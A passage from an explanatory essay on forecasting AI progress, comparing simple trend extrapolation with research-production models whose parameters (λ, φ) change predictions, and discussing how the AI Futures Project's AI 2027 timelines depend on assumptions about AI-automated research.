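The more elaborate models have the clearest advantage when an input is about to change. Suppose algorithms have improved 3× a year while research input also grew 3× a year, and then the input stops growing. Extrapolating the trend over time still gives 3× a year. Under the research equation, improvement has slowed two years later to 1.4× a year if λ is 1, or 1.8× if λ is 0.4. Data from before the break can't distinguish the two values of λ, but if the equation is roughly right, either value gives a much better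 forecast than the trend.

When AI takes over research, the unknown parameters matter more. Depending on which plausible value of the same ratio is used, ten doublings of research speed take 3 years or 26. The AI Futures Project's five-year revision also came mostly from changes to the model and its projected inputs, and little of it came from new evidence about AI. Nagy and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with their rule combining time and production. Extending a single trend line leaves fewer places to make a mistake, though a forecaster can still choose the wrong starting date.

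The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI both let users adjust the assumptions in their models and see how the results change, which made it possible to find out why the *AI 2027* dates were so early. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers than the length of tasks it can complete, if someone measured the speedup well every six months. These measurements would help show how AI's contribution to research is growing. A slowdown in compute would help separate the effects of λ and φ.
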